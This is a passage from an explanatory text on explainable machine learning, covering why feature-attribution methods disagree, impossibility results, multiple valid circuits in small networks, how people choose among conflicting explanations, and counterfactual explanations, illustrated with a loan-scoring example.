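Other conflicts come from approximation errors, for example when integrated gradients uses too few steps or LIME uses too few perturbations. A simple check is to run each method again with more steps or samples, which reduces these errors but does not remove disagreement that arises because the methods measure different things.

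### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. All but one said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and Shapley methods return shares of a probability. The researchers therefore compared ranks and signs. For two explanations of one prediction, they take the k features with the largest values in each, ignoring signs, and compute:

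feature agreement = the share of the k features that both explanations include

rank agreement = the share that both include in the same position

sign agreement = the share that both include with the same sign

Suppose one explanation's top three features are debt (−0.5), income (0.3) and age (0.1), and another's are debt (−0.4), age (−0.2) and rent (−0.1). Both include debt and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Debt is the only feature with the same rank in both, and also the only one with the same sign, so rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3.

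Two further measures compare how two explanations rank a whole list of features. Rank correlation is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, which would be about 0.5 for unrelated rankings.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods (the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP) to four datasets and, by their count, eight models. The models included logistic regression, tree ensembles and a small neural network for tabular data, an LSTM (an older type of text network) for news articles, and ResNet-18, an image classifier. For methods that use samples or steps, they used either enough that adding more would hardly change the explanations or far more than earlier work recommended. So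 sampling error can't explain much of the disagreement they found.

One of the tabular datasets was a version of COMPAS with seven features per defendant, in which the model predicts the COMPAS algorithm's own risk label. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. In those cases, features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers used k = 5, and any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. The lowest possible feature agreement was therefore 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

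For the news articles, k was 11, a quarter of the average length, and rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs. Random rankings would score about 0.02, so this is still slightly better than chance. Rank agreement is also a strict measure, because adding one word to the top of an otherwise identical list shifts every other word and reduces the score to 0. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, which suggests substantial but not complete disagreement.

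Agreement between methods varied most on images. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked regions of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked pixels. This doesn't show that model-agnostic methods agree better, because ranking a few large regions is probably much easier than ranking thousands of pixels.

The tabular results are more useful for comparing the two families. All four gradient-based methods are model-specific, but they formed two pairs, with strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between them. One pair was the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other was gradient times input and integrated gradients. The news articles fit the usual division between model-specific and model-agnostic methods somewhat better, since the gradient-based methods there correlated more with one another than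 with LIME or KernelSHAP. In the lending table, the matches cross that division, with the model-specific gradient agreeing with model-agnostic occlusion and integrated gradients agreeing with Shapley values.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may disagree more about more complex models, because these are harder to approximate. On both tabular datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression. But the split among the gradient-based methods also appeared with logistic regression, so it doesn't require a complex model.

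### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Even a linear model can produce this split. If the score is 2u + 0.5v and an input has u = 0.1 and v = 3, the gradient is (2, 0.5), which ranks u first, but gradient times input is (0.2, 1.5), which ranks v first. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of each feature, while gradient times input measures what each feature's actual value adds compared with zero. SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient. Integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and an unpenalised LIME fit match gradient times input if they replace features with zero. The difference doesn't show up for the lending applicant because all three features equal 1.

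*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives a general account of why methods disagree. It treats eight methods as versions of one procedure, which perturbs the input within some neighbourhood and finds the linear model that best approximates the original model on the perturbed inputs. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear model is fitted to the original model's output or its gradient.

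| Method | Perturbations | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise on every feature, shrinking to nothing | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise on every feature | Gradient |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data | Random noise on every feature | Output |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a number just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
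| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Output |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, with more weight on small sets | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets removed, with more weight on very small and very large sets | Output |

This account matches the results for a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed a second group that includes both model-specific and model-agnostic methods.

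A linear model that fits one neighbourhood well may fit another badly. For the loan applicant, occlusion corresponds to the linear model 0.7 + 0.2c, which gives exactly the right score for the full application and for each application with one feature removed. For an applicant with none of the features, it predicts 0.7, but the true score is 0. Every linear model of the three features is wrong by at least 0.175 on at least one of the eight applications.

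*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves a general version of this, a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type could achieve. So nobody can identify the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood. The theorem guarantees no error when the original model is itself linear, because the smallest worst-case error is then zero.

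*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proposes choosing among methods with a test called model recovery. An explanation should match the original model exactly when the model is simple enough to allow it. For the score 2u + 0.5v, the gradient recovers the weights 2 and 0.5, and gradient times input does not. The test is sensible for someone who wants the formula, but an applicant who wants to know what contributed to their actual score may prefer the gradient-times-input values, 0.2 and 1.5, which are just as correct. The test also leaves much of the choice open. For yes-or-no features, the paper recommends LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, which are among the methods that disagree about the loan.

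The method that scores best in a test of explanations also depends partly on the neighbourhood the evaluator chooses, meaning how the test perturbs the input. The same researchers changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the life-expectancy prediction moved. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers replaced the features with zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise instead.

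This framework doesn't cover some methods, such as Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so disagreements involving them need a different explanation.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Perturbations that only switch features on and off can miss how the output changes between those two states. A model that outputs sin(πx) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With zero as the replacement value, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all give x an attribution of zero at x = 1. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because completeness makes the attribution equal the difference between the two outputs. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is about −3.14, so a small change in x would change the output by about three times as much.

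Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general weakness of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

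Their argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Let income be a continuous number, in units that give this applicant an income of 1, and compare two models:

Model A: f = 0.5 × income

Model B: f = income up to 0.75, after which f falls as fast as it rose

Models A and B both return 0 for an income of 0 and 0.5 for an income of 1. With a baseline of 0, any method that satisfies completeness gives income an attribution of 0.5 in both models. But a little more income would raise the score in Model A and lower it in Model B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model the bank has, whereas the gradients (0.5 for Model A and −1 for Model B) would distinguish them.

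The main theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input and to models with many features. Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide whether a model rises or falls. Call the chance of being right about a rising model the specificity and the chance of being right about a falling one the sensitivity, each in the worst case over all models of that kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

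A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the small range that the analyst is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in a given way within that range and differently elsewhere, as the class of neural networks is. The lending model doesn't satisfy the first assumption because its features are yes-or-no. If the analyst knew that the model was linear, the second assumption would fail and the attribution would be informative.

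This worst-case result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks per dataset, and for 20 test inputs they varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range to see how the model actually responded. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing. The results were similar for ranges from 1% to 50%, so the failure wasn't limited to tiny changes.

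Shapley values divide up a prediction among the features and aren't meant to forecast the effect of changing one, but people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on a measure of patient survival. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether slightly more income would help an applicant, the bank can give the model the same application with slightly more income.

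*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach the even harsher conclusion that a single local explanation gives no tangible information about the decision function unless the developer asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This seems too strong for occlusion, because a reader who knows the original score can use an occlusion value to work out exactly what the model returns for one altered input. The conclusion is more convincing as a warning against treating that value as a description of the model's general behaviour.

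All of these results concern a single fixed model, but equally accurate models can also rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues, with a computer-checked proof, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to each model must change when the bank switches models. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked.

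More data can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared Shapley values across several well-performing models on five public datasets. The explanations varied a lot when the models had fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number of examples grew. But if every married applicant in the bank's records also has a steady income, more records of the same kind won't determine which feature the model should use.

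### Training models so that methods agree

Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training:

total = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much agreement counts. The disagreement term compares the gradient with integrated gradients, using the correlations of both their values and their ranks.

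With λ at 0.5, the pairwise rank agreement of these two methods on new inputs from California housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely better than for unrelated rankings, to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in an example with electricity data, but remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

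Agreement could have risen because the explanations became meaningless, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to the data. LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of electricity cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. This is good evidence that the explanations didn't become meaningless, but the test wouldn't detect an explanation that omits an important feature, such as marriage in the lending model.

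The penalty also made the networks more linear. In a separate test, Schwarzschild and colleagues used a standard penalty on large weights to make networks more linear, but agreement hardly improved. One reason is that methods can rank the features of even a perfectly linear model in opposite orders, as with the score 2u + 0.5v.

In the best case, a simpler model makes the same decisions and is easier to explain. The bank could replace its formula with 0.175 + 0.35a + 0.35b + 0.2c. Every score would move up or down by 0.175, but all eight decisions would stay the same. For our applicant, the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients, Shapley values with zeros and LIME's linear fit at any width would all give (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), which reveals the role of marriage. The bank could also read these weights directly from the formula, so it would hardly need a post-hoc explanation.

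The main objection is that methods can agree without being faithful to the model. With the original formula, the gradient, gradient times input and occlusion already agree on (0, 0, 0.2). A reader who took this as three independent confirmations would be very confident that only long residence mattered. The methods agree because they all measure the effect of small changes to the same application, so the three together reveal almost nothing more than one does. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable, and they leave it to future work to test whether people judge such models better. The penalty also produces a new model, as the Counterfactual Training of Hase and colleagues does, so it can't resolve a dispute about an existing one.

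### Several circuits in one network

Even full access to a network's internals may not narrow the possible explanations to one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria identify a single circuit and a single interpretation of it.

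Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

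Starting from the algorithm did not produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network whose states responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's did. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. These explanations conflict more seriously than the rows of the lending table, because they concern the same behaviour and meet the same standard but describe different computations. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

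It is unclear how far this extends to large models. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A large language model has far more neurons but also performs far more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

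Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three small language models with one to two billion parameters each. One question was who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. To answer Scar, the model has to identify the main character, Simba, which is the intermediate name. For each such question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate name. This usually made the model rank the intermediate name above the correct answer, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

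Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer alone. Among the questions where the whole group changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. It was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data. The study is a pilot with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers without checking the text the model would write.

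A second experiment shows that the choice of replacement value also matters inside a network. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same across questions. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held information about the particular city, although the first result alone would suggest that they did.

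Whether several valid circuits are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to predict or control the model's behaviour, and any of the valid circuits might be enough for that. A developer who wants to change an answer can use either of two separate groups of neurons. But if the developer removes one group to stop an unwanted behaviour, the other may still produce it.

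## How people choose among conflicting explanations

When a prediction has several explanations, someone has to choose which one to believe or pass on. People make similar choices about everyday events, which usually have many causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people choose. He found that they rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead pick one or two in fairly predictable ways.

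### How people select causes

People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so they look for a difference between the two cases. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an unmarried applicant with no steady income. The applicant might blame the lack of a steady income after thinking of a colleague who has one and got a loan, or blame being unmarried after thinking of a married neighbour who got a loan without a steady income. The same refusal by the same model can therefore have different explanations, depending on whom the applicant uses for comparison.

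People also prefer explanations that cite abnormal causes. One of Miller's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Faulty seals" seems a better explanation than "oxygen in the atmosphere", because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles don't have faulty seals.

People also pay attention to deliberate actions. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a man who came home late and found his wife dying. He had stopped at a bar for a drink, and three things outside his control, such as unusual traffic, had also delayed him. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

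Miller also describes a formula for how responsible a cause is for an outcome, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In experiments, a version of it predicted how people divided responsibility within a team better than two simpler models did. For the applicant with all three features, approval depends on income only after we remove the marriage, so N is 1 and income's responsibility is 1/2. Marriage also gets 1/2, while residence gets 0 because no change makes the decision depend on it. This result is sensible, but income and marriage are tied, so choosing between them depends on other preferences.

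People tend to prefer explanations that agree with what they already believe. They also tend to prefer simple explanations, even when these are less likely. In a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants could explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. Some participants saw figures implying that the combination was more likely, but it had to be much more likely before they chose it.

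Giving only some of an event's causes works well in conversation. A speaker who knows why a shuttle exploded can leave out the presence of oxygen because the listener already knows about it. With a post-hoc explanation, often neither the person giving it nor the person receiving it knows what the model's output was based on. A feature they leave out because it seems unlikely to matter may be one the model used.

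Miller thinks designers of explanation software should use these preferences. He treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, but suggests that a system meant to build trust could rank simplicity, generality and agreement with prior beliefs as highly as likelihood, or even higher. That seems unwise for the bank, because "steady income" is simple, true and expected, and would build trust in a seriously flawed model.

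People don't always prefer short explanations. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 people in the United States one of six written scenarios about an AI system's decision and asked them to rank six explanations of it. Overall, participants ranked a complete list of causes highest on every criterion, including trust and ease of understanding. In the scenario about a refused loan, however, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a customer who got the loan.

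In written comments, 135 participants justified their rankings by citing features they considered critical or unnecessary to the decision. In the loan scenario, one person wrote that unemployment was the most critical problem and no other reason mattered, while five considered demographic features, such as gender, marriage or age, irrelevant. They were judging what ought to matter, since the scenario gave them no model to examine. If the bank's model used marriage, people who reasoned this way would rank the explanation that revealed it lower. Comments about particular features were least common in the medical scenarios, probably because participants had fewer firm beliefs about what should matter there.

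### Choosing between two attributions

Data scientists routinely encounter conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement between explanations.

Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study of how people resolve such conflicts, with 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half from universities and half from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, labelled with the names of the methods, and was told to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending. Participants who saw any disagreement in a pair chose the explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends", then gave a reason.

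According to the paper's appendix, each pair of explanations was for the defendant for whom the two methods ranked the features most alike. In 68% of answers, people still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The study therefore covers choices between explanations about as similar as those two methods produced on this dataset.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%. These figures presumably count only the disagreements where the method was one of the two options, since KernelSHAP appeared in a third of the possible pairs. Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases, because they wanted more information, trusted neither explanation, or would ask an expert.

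Krishna and colleagues sorted the reasons for choosing a method into three main groups:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a more recent paper | 33% | Gradients hold only very close to the input |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% | It seems unlikely that every feature counted towards the prediction |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% | "I use LIME for structured data" |

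Of these reasons, the one about gradients is correct, but a method's publication date doesn't show how well it explains this particular network. The argument from tabular data has some basis, because a yes-or-no feature can't change by a small amount, but many participants seem to have been following custom.

The paper reports that 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The other two would try to measure fidelity. A sample this small can't give a reliable estimate for data scientists in general.

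### Confirmation bias and loyalty to a method

Confirmation bias and loyalty to a method can lead people to choose the same explanation for different reasons. Someone with confirmation bias favours an explanation because its content fits what they already believe, whichever method produced it, while someone loyal to KernelSHAP favours its explanation whatever the content. If we swapped the method names on two explanations, the loyal person would switch to the explanation now labelled KernelSHAP, and the person with confirmation bias would still choose the same list of features.

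Krishna and colleagues didn't swap the names, so their evidence comes from people's own accounts of their choices. The 32% who appealed to intuition come closest to showing confirmation bias. One of them remarked that gradient times input credited only age and race, which are sensitive features, and this could be a sign of biased data. A person could take this as a reason to reject the explanation or to investigate the model.

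The reasons participants gave for their choices are further evidence of loyalty to particular methods. When they chose integrated gradients, 86% of their reasons were about the merits of its paper. For KernelSHAP, the most common reasons were its suitability for tabular data (36%) and familiarity (25%). By contrast, 58% of the reasons for choosing SmoothGrad referred to the explanation on the screen.

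When the aim is to find flaws, always using the same explanation method may be less harmful than comparing several and keeping the most sensible result. An analyst who always uses KernelSHAP with zeros as replacement values will see the credit given to marriage in the lending model, even if it is unwelcome. An analyst who chooses among results may never report it. But always using occlusion would hide the role of marriage whenever an applicant also has a steady income.

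### Trust in popular tools

People may also trust a tool because many others use it. Unlike loyalty, this trust doesn't require knowing the method or having used it before. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with explanation software. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing them for a reason. Another said the same software was publicly available and "must be doing something right".

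Kaur and colleagues had participants examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Some used charts from the SHAP software, and others used charts from a generalized additive model, a readable type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious about this jump. On average, participants found 2.5 of the task's six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

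One participant who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant accepted the chart without having any prior belief about people aged 38, so this isn't confirmation bias in the usual sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the correct charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Confidence in the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, although the rearranged charts should have seemed less reasonable if people simply favoured explanations that matched their expectations. Those who saw the rearranged charts were less confident in the model, so they had noticed something odd, but they blamed the model for a fault in the charts.

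Their readiness to deploy the model did not differ significantly either. About two-thirds of all participants rated their readiness above neutral. Some made up stories to fit what they saw. One person with rearranged charts wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". This participant found a plausible story even for the wrong features, which suggests that being able to think of one is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

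A few participants used the charts as intended. One saw that marital status was the strongest predictor and asked whether it would be right to approve loans for married people but not single people. People who had more experience with machine learning or read the charts more accurately tended to be less willing to deploy the model, although this comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. Since each participant saw only one tool, we don't know from this study which explanation they would have chosen if two had conflicted.

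Understanding a chart may help people accept unwelcome information. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested visualizations from five tools, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors, on people who were not experts in machine learning. The better they understood an explanation of a biased model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model. The researchers also found that changing the design of the visualizations could increase understanding and perceived bias and reduce trust, so the relationship appears to be causal. Lower trust was appropriate because the models were biased.

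### Experts and laypeople

Experts have stronger expectations than laypeople, so they might be more likely to judge an explanation by whether it matches those expectations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie et al., 2023) tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw images with explanations and rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The models were imaginary. Han and colleagues drew the explanations' highlighted regions themselves and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

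Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. It also had an F-score, the share of perturbations on which the explanation's simple model gives the same output as the real model, or a similar one. The F-score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. This let the researchers separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of agreement with participants' knowledge.

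One task, in which the doctors were the experts, was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In another, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The table shows how much higher the average recommendation was when the explanation highlighted the relevant region, and how much higher it was when the F-score was high. An asterisk marks differences that Han and colleagues considered statistically significant.

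| Group and task | Relevant region, high F-score | Relevant region, low F-score | High F-score, relevant region | High F-score, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students after teaching, butterflies | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Doctors without teaching, butterflies | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |

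Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the claim about experts is strong. Agreement had a significant effect in every comparison among people who knew the task, including a third task, about butterflies, that the researchers taught to both groups in a short lesson. The effect therefore doesn't depend on years of training.

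The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four F-score comparisons for them was significant, and their recommendations for the X-rays hardly changed across conditions. When the highlighted region was relevant, the doctors responded more to the F-score than the students did (0.82 against 0.32), though neither difference was significant. Laypeople also had little other information to use, because they couldn't tell whether the highlighted region was the right one.

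The doctors' first result, the difference of 1.81, makes sense, because a doctor has good reason to reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of the lung. The second result is more worrying. An explanation with an F-score around 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so the region it highlights should hardly matter. Yet the doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher when the region was the one they expected. One doctor wrote that the match between the heat map and their knowledge was more important than any F-score.

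Experts may find an explanation plausible and still not want to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated arguments based on attributions the most plausible of three kinds. But in most cases they would not have used any of the generated explanations to explain their decision to a colleague.

### When prior knowledge is good evidence

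Preferring an expected explanation is not always a sign of bias. Explanation methods make errors, and someone who knows a lot about the model can sometimes recognise them. It would be irrational for that person to ignore either their own knowledge or the explanation.

Suppose a method credits marriage in 80% of cases where a model uses it and, by mistake, in 10% of cases where a model doesn't. One bank employee has seen thorough tests of the model and thinks there is only a 5% chance that it uses marriage. The method then credits marriage. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model uses it is now

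(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

so the employee is right to think that the explanation is probably mistaken. A second employee knows nothing about the model and starts at 50%. For this person the same calculation gives about 0.89. The two employees disagree about the same explanation, and both are reasoning correctly.

The first employee's doubt is justified because it rests on evidence about this model. For example, if the model had rejected married applicants without a steady income in the tests, an explanation based on marriage would need strong support. Doubting the explanation only because marriage shouldn't decide loans would be different, because that is a belief about good lending, which the model may not follow.

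A doctor's knowledge of X-rays has the same limitation. The doctor knows where a disease is visible, but a model can be accurate by using something else that happens to occur with the disease in its training data. High accuracy makes it somewhat more likely that the model uses the right region, but doesn't rule out such a shortcut.

Recent studies also give reason to doubt that an explanation is more likely to be faithful because people expect it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined ways of training models with guidance about which evidence to use. Some of these methods made explanations more plausible but improved fidelity less consistently, and the study concludes that fidelity can't be inferred from plausibility. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how well models' attributions matched human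 reasons and how well a small circuit preserved each model's behaviour. This study compared different models, however, so it doesn't directly show which of two explanations of the same model to prefer.

A convincing explanation isn't good evidence that the prediction is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

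Prior knowledge is most dangerous when checking a model for flaws, because the check is meant to test the belief that the model is sound. For the applicant with all three features, the anchor search can return "steady income" or "married". If an auditor sees both and always keeps the one that sounds right, the auditor will report "steady income". The auditor would have reported the same thing if the bank's formula had been 0.7 × a + 0.2 × c, which gives no weight to marriage. Since the auditor writes the same report for a flawed model and a sound one, the report should not make anyone more confident that the model is sound.

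The auditor may still feel more confident, because the explanation seems to confirm the original belief. This counts the belief twice, once in choosing the explanation and again in treating that explanation as new evidence. Miller describes an experiment that suggests people are likely to make this mistake. Participants listed observations that could explain an unfamiliar claim or be explained by it. Without receiving any new evidence, they then thought the claim more probable than people who had not made such a list.

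Even the well-informed employee should check the unexpected explanation before discarding it, because a 30% chance that the model uses marriage is too high for a bank to ignore. Checking takes one query, an application from a married person with no steady income and no long residence. The formula that ignores marriage would return 0, and the bank's actual formula returns 0.7.

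## Counterfactual explanations and selective reporting

A refused applicant normally sees only the explanation that the bank chooses to send. If the bank has several correct explanations and sends one that doesn't mention marriage, the applicant can't know that the others exist. Counterfactual explanations make this problem easy to study, because anyone who can query the model can confirm that each explanation is true, so the remaining question is why the bank chose the one it sent.

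Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on an income of £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the bank having to explain the internal workings of its model.

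### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by minimisation. For an input x and a desired output y′, the program looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output far from the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

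The applicant to the lending model who has long residence but neither a steady income nor a spouse scores 0.2, and approval needs 0.5. Let d be the sum of the changes to the three features, which for now can take any value between 0 and 1. With λ at 2, the best x′ is the original application, because any change adds more to the distance than it subtracts from the first term. The score rises to 0.43 with λ at 10 and to 0.49 with λ at 100. Reaching exactly 0.5 takes a total increase of 0.43 in income and marriage.

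The distance d is the same whether this increase goes entirely to income, entirely to marriage, or partly to each, so the loss doesn't determine how to divide it. If d adds up squared changes instead, the best counterfactual has 0.21 of a steady income and 0.21 of a spouse, which no applicant can have. Once the program forces each feature to be 0 or 1, a counterfactual that gives the applicant a steady income ties for best with one that gives the applicant a spouse.

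Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would bring a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 down to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, but a one-point change in either added the same distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (the typical distance of people's values from the median) and adding up the results. With this measure, the answer was an exam score of 32.4 and an unchanged grade average.

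This measure allows larger changes to features that vary a lot, and it tends to leave most features unchanged. It doesn't work directly for yes-or-no features, whose median absolute deviation is zero unless the two values are equally common. For these features, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, set the distance to 1 if the feature changes and 0 if it doesn't.

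The law-school example also shows that a counterfactual can leave out a relevant attribute even when nobody is hiding anything. The network gave Black students lower predictions. With the recommended measure, the counterfactuals included a change of race for both Black students in the example but for none of the three white students. A white student who saw only their own explanation might conclude that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

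### DiCE and its random search

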